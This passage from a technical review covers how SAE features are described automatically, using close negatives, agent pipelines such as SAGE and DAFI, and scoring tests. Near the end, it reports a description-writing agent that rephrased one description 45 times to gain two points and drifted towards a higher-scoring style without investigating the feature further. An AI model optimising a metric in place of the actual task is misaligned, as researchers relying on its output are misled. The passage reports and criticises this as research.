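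The ten "strongest" texts were not always very selective. On the Pile, 258 Pythia features fired at least once, but 115 of them fired on fewer than ten texts. For those 115, the strongest examples were all the examples there were, so the choice of recipe made no difference. A larger collection would give these features more examples and make the top ten more extreme for features that fire often.

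Van der Ben and colleagues used a single scorer and one layer of each model, and they call their variance estimates approximate. They recommend that papers state the collection, the number of activating examples and how the program selected them, the number of draws, and the explainer. They also suggest repeating the scoring on several draws before trusting a difference, and treating an ICC below 0.5 as a sign that the scores are unreliable. Comparing the descriptions with each other doesn't replace repeated scoring, because very different descriptions can still get a high similarity score. The descriptions of the Apertus feature that looked like passive constructions on Wikipedia and assembly comments on GitHub had an average similarity of 0.81, where identical texts score 1.

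## Adding non-activating examples and letting the explainer run tests

Only texts on which the feature does not fire can reveal that an explainer's description is too broad. Such texts are easy to find because an SAE feature is inactive on nearly everything, but a randomly chosen text usually gives the explainer no useful information.

### Why random texts rule out so little

A non-activating text rules out a description only if the description covers it. Suppose the "return" feature fires on 0.01% of texts, close to the figure Paulo and colleagues give for SAE features, and that a tenth of the texts containing "return" are financial. The description "the word *return*" then covers 0.1% of all texts, including 0.09% where the feature doesn't fire. If a description wrongly covers a share $e$ of texts, the chance that at least one of $n$ random texts contradicts it is $1 - (1 - e)^n$.

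| Rival description | Share of texts it wrongly covers | Chance that 20 random texts contradict it | Chance with 100 | Texts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word *return*" | 0.09% | 2% | 9% | about 3,300 |
| "any financial text" | 2% (assumed) | 33% | 87% | about 150 |
| "any text" | over 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Randomly chosen non-activating examples help rule out descriptions that match a large share of all text, but an explainer that has just read 40 sentences about investors is unlikely to write a description that broad. The wrong descriptions it is likely to write match text almost as rarely as the feature fires, so a random sample is unlikely to include text that exposes the mistake.

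Tests built from random negatives have the same gap, which is why "the word *return*" would probably pass detection scoring.

### Where close negatives come from

Work on logical rules has a formal definition of the negatives that do help, called *near misses*. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) starts from the rule that makes something an example of a concept, changes the rule as little as possible, and looks for a case that fits the changed rule but not the concept. For example, Karl is Emma's grandfather because he is the father of one of her parents. Changing "father" to "mother" gives Karl's wife Anna, who is a near miss. The *degree* of a near miss is the number of items swapped to reach it, which is one here because only Karl changes.

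Applying this definition requires already knowing the rule. A program explaining a feature has only the activations, so it must look for likely near misses and then run the network to check that the feature does not fire on them.

One way to find non-activating examples is to search by similarity. A small model turns every text in the collection into a vector, and the program keeps the texts that are closest to the activating ones but on which the feature does not fire. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) find close negatives by similarity in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. If the vectors mostly capture topic, the nearest texts to "The bank promised to return capital to bondholders" will be other sentences about banks and bonds. Those rule out the explanation "any financial text", but few of them will contain the word "return", so few can rule out the explanation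 "the word *return*".

The SAE itself can also supply non-activating examples. Each feature has a *decoder direction*, the column of $W_{dec}$ that it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Features with similar directions change the reconstruction in similar ways, so they probably stand for related things. The program can find a neighbouring feature, one whose direction is similar to the target's, and take texts on which the neighbour fires and the target doesn't. If "return" splits into several features by context, as Bricken and colleagues found for "the", a neighbour might fire on "return" in travel writing. Those texts would rule out the explanation "the word *return*", and a search by topic tends to miss them.

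It is unclear how well this works. In some models, one direction accounts for most of the variance in the activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that two features can look alike partly because both have a component along that direction, so the program should remove it before comparing features. Neighbouring features will also reveal gaps in the target feature, such as the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different feature fires instead. Such a negative may confuse an explainer, but it is a real part of the boundary.

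The program can also use a language model to change one phrase in an activating text. If the feature stops firing, the edited text is a non-activating example that differs from the original in one known way. If the feature still fires, the edited text is a new activating example that rules out overly narrow descriptions. Edited sentences may be less natural than the text the network usually processes.

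All three methods find texts near the boundary, where weak activations are more common. With a threshold of 1, a text with an activation of 0.9 counts as non-activating. If the feature is responding weakly to the right concept, that example would mislead the explainer. Using only texts with an activation of exactly zero is safer.

### Negatives in the test and negatives in the prompt

Ma and colleagues argue that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad and don't account for features that respond to several unrelated things. They test descriptions on the close negatives, which are more likely than random sentences to expose a description that covers too much. They also divide each description into separate components, to capture the unrelated things a feature responds to, and refine the descriptions step by step with a tree-based procedure. They report that the format and the procedure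 improve the descriptions, and that testing with close negatives reveals biases in existing methods.

The component format lets an explainer join several conjunctions with "or", as the earlier "stop" feature requires. But it also lets the explainer account for any stray activating text by adding a component for it. An explainer for the food feature that Paulo and colleagues studied might write "food, and also words near articles". A pipeline that allows several components therefore needs to penalize each extra component or include enough non-activating examples to test each component separately.

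A tree search usually keeps several candidate descriptions, revises each in more than one way, and continues from the best. This reduces the risk that the explainer settles on a wrong idea early and then only adjusts its details. But the search depends on the score that ranks the candidates. If the score uses random negatives, "the word *return*" already scores nearly perfectly, so the search has no basis for replacing it.

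The close negatives that Ma and colleagues describe serve mainly to test descriptions. In a test, negatives go to the scorer, so they affect a description's score but not its wording. To teach the explainer, labeled negatives go in its prompt, where they can rule out rival descriptions before it writes one. Paulo and colleagues' pipeline uses non-activating texts only for testing.

The non-activating examples shown to the explainer should not also be used to score its description. An explainer that has seen the village and dividend sentences could write "*return* in financial text, but not about villages or dividends", and the useless exceptions would raise its score on those two sentences. A loop that keeps revising a description until its test score rises can also fit the description to the test texts, even if the explainer never sees them. The final score should come from non-activating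 examples that the loop never used.

Scores from close negatives are also not comparable with scores from random ones. Suppose a test has 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts. The description "the word *return*" would score close to 100% with random negatives, but 75% if half of the negatives contained "return" in other contexts.

### Showing a model both kinds of image

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, measured what non-activating examples add when a model sees them directly. They studied SAE features from two image networks, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, using two sets of bird photographs (NABirds and CUB), one set of car photographs, and ImageNet, which covers many kinds of everyday objects. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra received evidence about each feature and then chose which of two new images activated it more, so guessing would be right half the time.

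Each pair of new images was more similar than 99% of random pairs, but the feature's activation on one image was less than 15% of its activation on the other. Each combination of network and collection had 1,000 features, with five pairs per feature.

The evidence included "top" images, which had high activations and an overlay showing where the feature was active, and "bottom" images, which had the lowest activations. To make "edited" images, the program took a top image, raised or lowered the feature inside the network's representation, and used a second network to turn the result back into a picture. The same OpenAI model wrote the one-sentence descriptions from the top images. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

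| Evidence | NABirds, DINOv3 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | Average of all eight combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 74.1 | 63.6 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 74.7 | 66.8 |
| Top and edited | 68.2 | 71.4 | 67.5 |
| Top and bottom | 73.0 | 76.9 | 71.7 |
| Top, bottom and edited | 74.8 | 76.2 | 72.7 |

Adding bottom images raised accuracy in all eight combinations, by 5 points on average. Adding edited images to the top and bottom ones raised it by another point on average. With 5,000 pairs per combination, one point is close to the likely sampling error, so the main evidence for edited images is that they helped in seven of the eight combinations.

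A smaller comparison on 200 NABirds features is more relevant to an explainer that has to write a description. Predictions were 62.9% correct with descriptions written from top images alone, and 67.3% correct with descriptions written from top and bottom images. Adding edited images as well gave 67.1%, although a model that looked at the same images directly got 72.9%. Gu and colleagues suggest that one short sentence can hold only a limited amount of information. These numbers are better for comparisons within the 200 features than for comparisons with other experiments, because accuracy was 70.6% instead of 63.4% on another set of 200 features from the same collection and network, apparently with the same kind of top images.

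Bottom images are only partly informative as negatives. Gu and colleagues chose them for low activation, without regard to how much they resemble the top images. Most of these features are probably inactive on most images, so many images tie for the lowest activation, and a bottom image is little different from a random negative. In a collection of bird photographs, a random negative is still a bird and shares many properties with a top image, while in ImageNet it could be an unrelated object such as a teapot. Consistent with this, bottom images added between 3.9 and 6.9 points on the bird and car collections and about 2 points on ImageNet, although some of the difference may be because ImageNet accuracy started higher.

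The look-alike pairs in the test are much closer to what teaching theory recommends. Showing some pairs like these as evidence and testing on others would check fairly directly whether close negatives teach better than distant ones, but Gu and colleagues did not try this.

One of their bird features shows why closeness matters. The top and bottom images suggest that the feature tracks pale tail feathers, but it could also be tracking the tail's pose, how prominent the tail is, or whether the bird is flying. The edited images change only how white the tail is, which leaves colour as the only explanation.

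An edited image and its original are therefore like a matched pair of texts, but the edited image's label is less reliable. When the researchers ran edited images back through the network, the feature's activation had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. Editing also shows the effect of pushing the representation along the decoder direction, which may differ from what makes the feature fire.

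### Agents that write their own tests

A pipeline can also let the explainer ask for the examples it needs. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built an agent that does this with several copies of a language model in different roles. It works as follows:

1. The explainer reads the ten strongest activating texts and proposes several descriptions. At least one must concern inputs on which the feature should stay silent.
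2. For each description, the agent writes a short test text.
3. The program runs the text through the network and reads off the feature's activation.
4. The agent accepts the description, drops it, revises it, or keeps it and tries a different test.
5. A reviewer checks whether the evidence is sufficient and can ask for more tests. The agent then combines the accepted descriptions into one.

Neuronpedia described one feature in Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, as covering English negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE's agent tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation on either, and concluded that the feature responds to "can't". Another feature's description was about locks in multithreaded code, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. The agent tried "He turned the lock on the door", and the feature did not activate. That sentence serves the same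 purpose as the one about returning to the village, but the agent wrote it without searching a text collection.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with one-shot, Neuronpedia-style descriptions, using GPT-5 as the explainer for both. They tested 40 features from each of three models and scored the descriptions in two ways. *Generative accuracy* is the share of new sentences, written from the description alone, that activate the feature above half its maximum in the original ten texts. *Predictive accuracy* is a simulation score, the correlation between predicted and real activations. The table averages their results over the four layers of each model.

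| Model | Generative, one-shot | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, one-shot | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

SAGE's gain in generative accuracy is large, but the score favours SAGE because the agent also works by writing sentences and checking whether the feature fires, which is almost exactly what the score measures. The score also doesn't penalise descriptions that are too narrow. If the Qwen feature also fired on "cannot", every sentence written from the "can't" description would still activate it. Predictive accuracy can detect this mistake because it uses held-out texts with high, medium and low activations. SAGE's average gain in predictive accuracy was 0.07. With only ten features per layer, the results for single layers are rough.

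In theory, the agent is an active learner, and its best test is a text on which its remaining descriptions disagree. With four equally likely descriptions, two well-chosen texts could identify the right one. SAGE instead writes most tests to check one description at a time, using a text that should activate the feature if the description is right. Such a test can show that a description is too broad, but not that it is too narrow. For example, every test text for "*return* in text about paying investors" would activate the feature, so the agent would accept the description without ever trying a sentence about savings. Negative controls help only if the agent happens to pick a text that the feature does fire on.

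Activation feedback can also improve the explainer before it sees a new feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses activations to train the explainer to prefer some descriptions over others. Neuronpedia had described one feature as web development instructions, but sentences written from that description did not activate it at all. The trained explainer described it as code in Dart, a programming language, and named particular objects that appear in such code. For another feature, it changed the description from "third-person singular verbs" to the word "Hates" in film titles. These are hand-picked successes, but one well-chosen test would have exposed the error in each earlier description.

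### Testing both sides of a description

Liu and colleagues give their agent, DAFI, a score that also looks for descriptions that are too narrow. A language model writes one set of texts that the description covers and another set of similar texts that it excludes. The score combines two shares:

$$\text{Act} = \text{share of covered texts that activate the feature}$$

$$\text{Bnd} = \text{share of excluded texts that don't}$$

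$$S_{in} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Act} \cdot \text{Bnd}}{\text{Act} + \text{Bnd}}$$

This is the harmonic mean, which is low if either share is low. The excluded texts follow the close negatives of Ma and colleagues.

Act and Bnd are calculated from the texts that the description covers or excludes, whereas sensitivity and specificity are calculated from the texts that do or don't activate the feature. A description that is too broad lowers Act, because the feature doesn't fire on some of the texts the description covers. One that is too narrow lowers Bnd, because the feature fires on some of the texts just outside it. "*Return* in text about paying investors" would score well on Act and poorly on Bnd, provided that the model includes writing about savings among the texts just outside the description.

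DAFI repeats its loop up to ten times and keeps the best version. When Act is low, it narrows the description to the pattern it has observed. When Bnd is low, it adds explicit exclusions and writes harder boundary texts. The second repair is odd, because a low Bnd means the feature fires on texts outside the description, which would normally be a reason to widen it. Exclusions make sense if the description was so vague that it covered the boundary texts.

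On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE 78.3%. DAFI's first attempt, before any refinement, scored 82.1%, already above SAGE's final score, so part of its lead comes from something other than the refinement loop. Refinement added 9.3 points, which is a better estimate of the loop's effect than the gap between the two methods, though the loop optimises the same score used to measure it.

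DAFI can also start without a collection of text. It puts every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template such as "The ..." and checks which ones activate the feature. For one feature, this took 87% less processing than a pass over the collection. The first descriptions scored 72.7%, and the refined ones scored 88.5%. The lower initial score is expected because a feature that depends on its context, like the "return" feature, may not fire on a single word. The loop made up most of the difference by testing longer contexts.

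These agents use far more tokens than a one-shot prompt. DAFI used about 760,000 per feature and SAGE about 800,000, while a one-shot prompt with 40 examples of 32 tokens needs a few thousand. DAFI's figure also covers its work on how the feature affects the output. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, scored slightly higher than DAFI on 25 features, at 94.0%, but used 13.3 million tokens on each. Agents are therefore better suited to the few features a researcher cares about than to a whole dictionary.

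The agent may need less compute as it learns which tests work. DAFI saves notes on its successful revisions and consults them for later features. When it used notes from Gemma features to explain features of a different model, Qwen3-1.7B, its score rose from 75.3% to 80.5% and it used 14.5% fewer tokens.

An agent of this kind checks its description only on texts it writes. It could adopt the pool check from Dasgupta and colleagues' black-box algorithm. A scorer would then test each new description on a collection of close negatives.

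### Features that seemed to track reasoning

Weak negatives can mislead researchers as well as explainers. Language models often write out intermediate steps before answering a hard question, and several research groups have looked for SAE features that represent this reasoning. They commonly compare each feature's activations on text that contains worked reasoning with its activations on ordinary text, and call the features with the largest difference "reasoning features". The ordinary text is a random negative, and it differs from worked reasoning in vocabulary, tone and layout as well as in the reasoning, so the comparison can't show which of these the feature responds to.

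Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested such claims with much closer comparisons in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. Ma also led the paper on close negatives. The team ran the usual comparison in 22 configurations of model, layer and dataset, and took the 100 features with the largest difference in each.

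They first found the words that activated each feature most in reasoning text, such as "wait" or "let", and inserted three of them into passages without any reasoning. They also tried two- and three-word phrases and words with their usual context. They measured the effect with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. Depending on the configuration, between 45% and 90% of the features responded at least weakly ($d \geq 0.2$) to the inserted words. The share with a large effect ($d \geq 0.8$) ranged from 23% to 66% in the configurations they report in most detail. Since they counted the strongest effect over all the ways of inserting words, some of the weak responses may be due to chance.

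Next they took features that did not respond to inserted words and had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, attack the claim that they track reasoning. The model guessed what each feature responded to and then wrote two kinds of text:

- passages without reasoning that fit the guess, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that opens with "Okay, the biggest issue". These counted if their activation was more than half of the feature's maximum on the reasoning samples.
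- paraphrases of reasoning passages that kept the argument but changed the style. These counted if their activation was below a tenth of that maximum.

The model had up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three of each. None of the 248 features it tested passed as a genuine reasoning feature, and it judged with high confidence that 236 were responding to something else. Many fired on phrases that open a plan, such as "Let's break down", or on the formal phrasing of textbook problems.

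The coffee-machine passage activates the feature, which shows that the label "reasoning" is too narrow. The paraphrase, a close match that doesn't activate it, shows that the label is also too broad. A program could put both texts into an explainer's prompt. The label "informal phrases that open an explanation" would fit them far better.

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why SAE features might settle on such phrases. Suppose the activation on reasoning text is the sum of a recurring cue of size $a$ in one direction, such as the word "wait", and a varied part of total size about $b$, spread over $k - 1$ other directions. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on feature activations and one feature per direction, the best value for each feature is

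$$z_i = \mathrm{sign}(h_i)\,\max\!\left(|h_i| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\right),$$

where $h_i$ is the activation's size along direction $i$. Anything smaller than $\lambda/2$ becomes zero. Let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. The cue keeps 0.9 of its size. If the varied part is spread over 900 directions, its typical size in each is only 0.03, well below the cut-off of 0.1, and their bound implies that less than 0.3% of its squared size survives. So the features can represent the cue well and nearly lose the rest, even when the network's activation contains both in equal measure. This is a simplified model of how an SAE encodes an activation, and Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for their experiments.

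Finding no genuine features among 248 is striking, but the criteria are strict. A feature fails if it fires on some passages that merely sound like reasoning, or if it misses some paraphrases. A capable model with ten rounds to search could probably find such cases for many features that people consider well understood. The main results don't include the same test on a well-understood feature, such as one for Arabic script, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure is specific to reasoning. Ma and colleagues also limit their claim to single features selected by the usual comparison. Information about reasoning could be spread over many features, and then no description of a single feature would capture it.

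## Testing whether the boundary was learned, and where the approach breaks

An explainer has learned a feature's boundary if its description leads to correct predictions on texts the explainer has never seen. A fair test uses new texts from both sides of the boundary, including some that activate the feature only weakly, and scores the description on those predictions rather than on how plausible it sounds.

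The invented "return" feature from earlier shows what happens when a test leaves something out. Its 1,000 activating texts consist of 600 about paying investors, 300 about savings, and 100 unrelated ones with weak activations. Suppose the 100 unrelated texts don't contain the word "return" and a scorer applies every description without error. Half of the close negatives have "return" outside finance, and half are financial texts without it. The table gives the average of sensitivity and specificity.

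| Description | Strongest texts, random negatives | Whole range, random negatives | Whole range, close negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "*return* in financial text" | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| "the word *return*" | 100% | 95% | 70% |
| "*return* in text about paying investors" | 100% | 80% | 80% |

All three descriptions score perfectly on a test that uses only random negatives and the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Testing on weakly activating texts shows which description is too narrow, and testing on close negatives shows which is too broad. Detection scoring, as Paulo and colleagues run it, matches the middle column.

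Detection and fuzzing check only whether the feature fires. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose a test that also checks how strongly it fires. The scorer sees three texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's activation range, and ranks them using only the description. Guessing gets the whole order right one time in six.

They checked this test on 80 synthetic features, comparing the correct description of each with one that swapped the high and middle levels. The correct description scored higher on the ranking test for all 80 features, and on a test of predicting the activation in fixed bins for 67. On tests of only whether the feature fires, it scored higher for at most 22, and those tests could hardly do better because the swap doesn't change which texts activate the feature. But a description can rank three texts correctly and still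 be wrong about where the feature stops firing, so a ranking test doesn't replace a test of the boundary.

Zhang and Wang then ran the ranking test on features from more than 600 SAEs. Scorers got the order right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that account for the largest share of activation, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small and did not appear in two of the seven SAE designs, but it suggests that the features an SAE relies on most are slightly harder to describe.

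### When careful descriptions score badly

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked automated descriptions by hand in a project for SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. They took the first 50 features of an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Delphi, EleutherAI's software for the standard pipeline, wrote the descriptions. To pass, a description had to cover most of the feature's activations, take one or two sentences, hold up against edge cases, have a clear scope, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Of the 50 descriptions, 19 failed:

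- Seven were too narrow or too broad.
- Seven described inputs when the feature's effect on the output would have described it better.
- Three were unclear or too long. One used 89 words to list days and time markers, where the researchers needed 14.
- Two were wrong. One said "short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u".

With only 50 features, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to a half.

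They then built an agent with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to fix these failures. The agent could fetch weak and non-activating examples, write matched pairs of texts, and *steer* the model by raising or lowering a feature while the model writes. For a feature that seemed to be about the word "video", the agent wrote sentences about music videos, saw no activation, and concluded that the feature was about recorded evidence. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, thousands of times what Paulo and colleagues estimate for a one-shot description.

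Finally, experienced interpretability researchers described features using Neuronpedia, including its test box and steering. The table gives average scores on the 27 features that were described with all three methods.

| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features where it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
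| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The difference between Delphi and the agent is small for a sample of 27 features, and the two won equally often. The human result is surprising because the experts wrote their descriptions to satisfy the five criteria, and Parkhamchuk and Payne consider those descriptions better.

One explanation is that the scorer handles careful descriptions badly. For one feature, Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human description, which also included "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. The human description covers every text that Delphi's does, so a scorer that applied both faithfully could do worse with the human one only on non-activating texts that contain "thus far" or "to date". If the non-activating texts were random, very few would contain either phrase. The scorer probably misread the longer description.

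Another human description, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5% on detection, although it had predicted the feature well in manual tests. A useless description should score about 50% on a balanced test, so a score this low also suggests a problem with the scorer. The embedding scores are consistent with this. Embedding scoring doesn't need a language model to apply the description, and the experts were less than two points behind on it.

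The other explanation is that the features themselves limit the scores. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that a feature's strongest examples often look clean, while the weaker activations, more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. When they grouped the features by the share of activation that falls on the single most common token, the best scores averaged 91.6% for the five most concentrated features and 76.7% for the five most diffuse. For many features, there may be no short sentence that covers the weaker activations.

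A limit in the features could explain why an agent with many more tools does no better than Delphi, and why diffuse features score lower. It can't explain why the experts did so much worse, since all three methods described the same features. Even on the most concentrated features, where a short description should be easy to find, the experts scored 22 points below the best method. The scorer, or how well the style of the descriptions suits it, is a more likely cause of that gap. In Paulo and colleagues' study, human descriptions scored about as well as automated ones, so human authorship alone doesn't lower a score.

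All of this evidence comes from 27 features of one SAE, and the same small model wrote and scored the automated descriptions. Giving the experts' descriptions to a stronger scorer, or to people, would show how much of the gap comes from the scorer.

While optimising for the scores, the agent spent 45 attempts rephrasing one description to gain two points and investigated nothing further. As the researchers revised its instructions, it drifted towards Delphi's style, which received higher scores. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring description beat both Delphi and the agent. A high-scoring description may still explain the feature badly to people, so a teacher can't rely on this score.

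### Disagreement among explainers

Kim and colleagues use agreement between explainers as a check that doesn't depend on one model's judgement. For each of 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B, they collected descriptions from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Their program splits each description into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. The agreement score reaches 1 when every phrase belongs to a group that includes phrases from all three explainers.

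Of the three explainers, Llama got 20 examples from across the activation range, while the other two descriptions came from Neuronpedia, which used different inputs. When the explainers disagree, the cause could be the models or the examples. A cleaner design would give all three the same texts, or give one model three different sets.

Three experts then used the agreement scores, the examples and the usual test scores to sort features into categories. Each labelled about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended those labels to the rest. Across the three sessions, 45% to 51% of features had faithful descriptions, while 43% to 46% had activating examples with no coherent pattern, a category Kim and colleagues call *Noisy Activation*. These totals are rough because the classifier's labels were much less accurate than the experts' own.

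To compare experts with automated scores, one of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 233 features again, and the researcher settled the final labels. A rule based only on the scores identified 10% of the noisy features and labelled 58% of them as well explained. The experts identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features in their sessions. The rule was better at recognising well-explained features, so the experts were stricter in general. On a measure that weighs all five categories equally, each expert scored 0.37 to 0.41, barely above the rule's 0.36, but the three together scored 0.62.

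A program that relies on its scores may therefore keep many features that have no teachable concept. The reference labels are one researcher's judgement, though, and a feature that looks noisy to a person could follow a rule the person missed. One expert rejected "missing" as a description of a feature after finding few examples that matched, then accepted it after noticing paraphrases such as "citation omitted". Kim and colleagues suspect that reading the explainers' shared phrases first had biased this expert, and recommend looking at the examples before the descriptions.

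### Testing the examples directly

Some tests leave out the description. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapt an older test in which people look for the odd word in a list. They show the reader five short texts. Four activate the feature, all from the same tenth of its activation range, and one is an *intruder* that activates other features but not this one. They mark the active tokens in the four and random tokens in the intruder. The reader has to find the intruder, and guessing works 20% of the time.

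The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features from SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model, and were right 65% of the time, or 78% with the strongest examples. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually scored lower on the same test, but its scores put the features in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.85).

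An intruder test measures whether four examples are enough for a reader to recognise a fifth text that doesn't belong. It avoids the problem with long descriptions because nobody has to write or apply one. But the intruder isn't a close negative. A reader who believes the "return" feature fires on any financial text would reject an intruder about gardening and never discover the mistake. Using close negatives such as the village sentence as intruders would make it test the boundary.

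Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test whether a feature fires on new texts that should fall inside its boundary. For each feature, they collect 15 activating texts, ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts like them, and measure the share that activate the feature. They call this share the *feature sensitivity*. It is a property of the feature, unlike the sensitivity of a description.

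In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features, most features fired on most of the new texts, but some that seemed easy to interpret did not. Of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth.

The new texts that failed to activate a feature might have been bad imitations of its activating examples. To check, annotators compared texts with those examples without knowing where the texts came from. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. The check covered only 62 failed texts, but just one seemed unrelated.

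Average feature sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs: 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million features, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 in those with 65,000. The real figures may be lower, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that stopped firing on shortened texts. These exclusions removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs.

Someone who learned the concept from a feature's examples would predict wrongly on a new text that looks just like them but does not make the feature fire. In teaching theory, this text would be an excellent close negative. A pipeline could save such texts and show them to the explainer, which might then find the missing condition. If no condition separates them from the activating texts, the explainer cannot state a rule for the feature's boundary.

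Adding automated descriptions to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think this is because some descriptions are too general. The examples contained information that the descriptions left out.

### Where features don't behave like concepts

The choice of threshold matters most if a feature's meaning changes with its activation. Paulo and Belrose checked for this with a variant of the intruder test in which all five texts activate the feature, but one comes from a different part of its range. If a feature stood for a single yes-or-no concept, its weak and strong examples would look alike, and finding the odd one out would be guesswork. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among four of the strongest 51% of the time. When the four were weak and the odd one was strong, it succeeded only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing,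 possibly because the strong example looked like the clearest member of the group.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) assigns meanings to ranges of activation instead of whole units. Switching off one range of an SAE feature removed the targeted concept about as well as switching off the whole feature, with less damage to related concepts and the model's fluency. A teacher could therefore treat each threshold as a separate target. The invented feature could stand for "*return* in financial text" above 1 and "*return* in text about paying investors" above 5. The teacher would then need a set of examples for each threshold, and a test that covers only whether the feature fires would not measure whether the learner knew the extra detail.

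A feature with several unrelated meanings needs examples of each. If a second meaning accounts for 1% of a feature's activating texts, a random sample of 40 will miss it about two times in three. The 40 strongest examples will always miss it if its activations are weaker than those of the other meanings. A description that omits this meaning loses only about half a point on a balanced detection test, so the omission is hard to notice from the score.

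According to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), most methods for describing neurons assign one description to each neuron. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) allows a feature to have several descriptions, or none. Allowing none is useful for a teacher. A version-space learner can detect when no concept in its class fits all the examples, because its version space becomes empty. A language model asked for the common pattern will usually write one anyway.

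Features can also fail to fire on cases that their concept seems to cover. Tian and colleagues describe one cause, *feature absorption*, which David Chanin and colleagues identified. An SAE may have one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. Using both on a text about algebra incurs a larger sparsity penalty than using one, so training can stop the mathematics feature from firing there. One of Kim and colleagues' experts found a similar split between a feature that fires on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and one that fires on "state".

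The boundary between those two features can be taught, because "words starting with *sta*, except *state*" is a clear rule and one non-activating example can supply the exception. But a person would be unlikely to guess the exception without that example, and describing each feature alone gives a misleading picture of how the model treats the group. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes the logic in terms of sets, where a unit that is active on all of a broad concept must be active on every narrower concept inside it. A mathematics feature that doesn't fire on algebra therefore can't represent all of mathematics, even if its examples suggest that it does.

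Some features are better described by what they do to the output. Parkhamchuk and Payne put about 15% of the features they examined in this group. An expert described one as anticipating a next word to do with applications, and that description scored 55% on detection. Delphi's description of a pattern in the feature's inputs scored 85.5%. The agent could have found the feature's effect on the output by steering, but it rarely steered because steering didn't raise its scores.

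Zhang and Wang explain why a feature's inputs may not predict its effect on the output. The weights that read an activation determine when a feature fires, and its decoder direction determines what it adds. In one SAE, they found a feature that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessive words such as "whose". The features fired on 316 and 57 tokens respectively, with only 7 in common. Yet adding either feature's decoder direction to the model's activations made the word "aim" more likely, and the two directions had very similar overall effects on the output. Examples of where each feature fires would teach a reader two different rules, but not that the features do almost the same thing.

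A teacher could also show outputs with the feature raised and lowered, but the learner would then have a second concept to learn and would need a separate test. Liu and colleagues score descriptions of the output separately. A description earns credit for covering the words that the feature makes more likely and loses credit for words it wrongly includes. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how well a combined description connects the inputs with the outputs.

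The remaining difficulty is a feature whose activating texts match no concept the learner has. *A Geometric View* treats learning a concept as matching the set of inputs a human concept covers to the region where a unit fires. If no human concept covers nearly the same inputs, more examples will only help the learner choose the least bad description. Paulo and Belrose add that a person may recognise a feature's examples without being able to put the pattern into words. For such a feature, showing the examples could work better than any description.

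### Descriptions without examples

Another approach describes a feature from its direction, without showing the model any text on which the feature fires. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to describe SAE features this way. The model receives a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation. At one layer, the program adds the feature's decoder direction to the model's internal representations of some of the prompt's tokens, scaled to about a fifth of those representations' average length. The later layers then turn the altered representations into a description.

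Without training, this almost never works. Meng and colleagues trained the later layers on up to 48,000 features paired with descriptions from Neuronpedia, after a language model had filtered out the poor ones. They tested the trained model on other features and had a language model judge whether each new description agreed with Neuronpedia's. The table gives the percentage that agreed, for versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters.

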